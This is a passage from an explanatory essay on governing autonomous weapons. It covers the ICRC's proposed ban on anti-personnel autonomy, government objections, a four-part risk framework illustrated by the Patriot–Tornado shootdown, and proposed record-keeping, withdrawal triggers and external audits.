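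The definition of an autonomous weapon may also create a loophole. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the expert group's chair said on 4 September 2026 that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen themselves, such as a particular military formation. If they choose only a class of targets, such as all tanks, and the weapon selects among them, the weapon still counts as autonomous. An army might therefore avoid rules on autonomous weapons by describing its targets as one formation, even if the weapon has to identify which vehicles belong to it.

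### The proposed ban on targeting people

The ICRC's ban would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and any other weapon whose target profile represents people. A weapon that recognises tanks could remain legal even though its attacks kill the tanks' crews.

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. The risk applies to wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. The ICRC also warns that police could end up using the weapons, and that armed groups and criminals could acquire or misuse them. On 3 December, Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) repeated the call for a ban.

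A ban's main drawback would arise in places where nearly everyone is a combatant. In a trench in an area civilians fled long ago, an autonomous weapon might identify fighters very reliably, and an army without one might have to send its own soldiers. A welfare calculation for that trench could favour using the weapon, but it would probably leave out the risk that police forces and armed groups later copy the weapon. The result would also depend on the weapon recognising a soldier who surrenders in the last few seconds. The case for the ban is therefore stronger than the trench example alone suggests, although nobody has measured how many soldiers would die because of it.

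Several governments reject any new binding rules. Russia and the United States are among those that argue existing law is enough, according to ThePrint. Turkey told the expert group that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument, and that references to human control should not require constant direct control of a weapon. Turkey also wanted to protect legitimate military research and avoid having to share source code or training data. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the November 2026 review conference did not agree to negotiate binding rules.

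The governments are partly right about existing law, which already bans indiscriminate attacks and weapons whose effects nobody can limit. But it does not specify how many hours a weapon may fly or how large an area it may search, so two armies could apply the same law and set very different limits.

Another objection is that limits will not hold because the technology is too useful. UNIDIR's 2016 paper describes the view that autonomous weapons are a condition to manage, since governments are unlikely to abandon them or even constrain them meaningfully. The ICRC points to earlier agreements, such as the St Petersburg Declaration and the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, as evidence that states can act before a weapon causes widespread suffering. But those agreements covered fairly narrow types of weapon, while autonomy could be useful in almost any weapon.

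### Judging the overall risk

Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out a practical problem with banning unpredictable weapons. Predictability is a matter of degree, so somebody has to decide how unpredictable a weapon must be to be banned. A highly unpredictable weapon might be acceptable if it could do almost no harm.

Blanchard and colleagues would judge a weapon's overall risk instead, using a framework from climate research. It has four parts, and the Tornado case illustrates each of them:

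- *Hazard* is the source of danger. For the Tornado, this included the very broad criteria for classifying missiles.
- *Exposure* covers the people and things that the hazard could reach, such as the aircraft flying 41,000 sorties.
- *Vulnerability* is whatever makes them easier to harm, such as an IFF failure that the crew did not know about.
- *Response* covers the measures that reduce the risk. A shared picture of the airspace would have been one, but the battery did not have it.

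The parts can affect one another. Without the missing communications equipment, the Patriot crew had less information and may also have found it harder to obtain the unencrypted IFF codes. A reviewer who checked each item separately might have judged each one tolerable and missed the danger they posed together.

Blanchard and colleagues also want assessors to consider how good their background knowledge is. This matters in an unforeseen situation because a "low risk" rating could mean either that thousands of realistic trials went well or that nobody could think of anything that might go wrong. A reviewer should insist on seeing the evidence alongside the rating.

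Under the framework, somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Blanchard and colleagues would leave this to discussion in a forum that represents everyone concerned, but they admit it is hard to say who belongs to the relevant community when the rules are international. Villagers living where a weapon will fly bear much of the risk but are unlikely to have a seat. Without them, the forum may accept a risk that falls mostly on people outside it, which would be unacceptable under Simpson and Müller's objection to shifting danger onto a minority.

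### Records and withdrawal

After each use, the army should be able to reconstruct what the weapon did and whether the situation was one that its reviewers had considered. Besides the options, estimates and weights discussed earlier, the record should include:

- the software version and the operating limits in force;
- the weapon's position, checked against a source other than satellite navigation;
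- every alarm about unfamiliar inputs, every lost radio link and every attempt to reach a person;
- attacks that the weapon started and broke off;
- what investigators found at the target, or the fact that nobody looked.

The last item prevents an army from treating a lack of reported mistakes as success. If investigators visit only 20 of 100 targets and find no mistakes, the army has learned very little about the other 80. Records of broken-off attacks are useful because they can reveal a problem before it kills anyone. If a weapon breaks off attacks on ten school buses in a week, somebody should investigate why it selected them.

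The reviewers should set the conditions for withdrawal before the first use, when nobody yet has an attack to justify. Suppose trials suggested a rate of one wrongful strike in 1,000 attacks. If that rate were correct, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful strike in the first 100 attacks, but only a 0.5% chance of two or more. One wrongful strike should therefore suspend the weapon's use in similar conditions until investigators can explain it, and a second should lead to full withdrawal and a new review.

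Other events should trigger a new review even if nobody has died:

- The weapon attacks outside its operating limits.
- The share of scenes that it flags as unfamiliar rises sharply.
- The enemy adopts a tactic that the tests did not include.
- The army wants to use the weapon in a new region or season, or with different weights.
- An exercise reveals a serious fault and nobody fixes it by a fixed date.

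The last condition might have forced the American military to deal with the IFF problem before 2003. The Patriot case also shows that a suspension can be too narrow. The two losses were 11 days apart and involved different classifications, so suspending automatic engagement only for suspected anti-radiation missiles would have left the second aircraft in danger. But switching off every battery would have left troops exposed to Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. This compromise keeps the defence running but may slow it down in a heavy attack.

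Somebody also has to be willing to order the withdrawal. A commander who depends on a weapon for tomorrow's battle has a strong reason to call a mistaken strike a one-off. An outside auditor with the power to suspend the weapon would be better placed to decide. Blanchard and colleagues list mandatory external audits and compulsory reporting among possible safeguards. The approval could also expire after, say, 30 days unless the auditor had read the records and renewed it.
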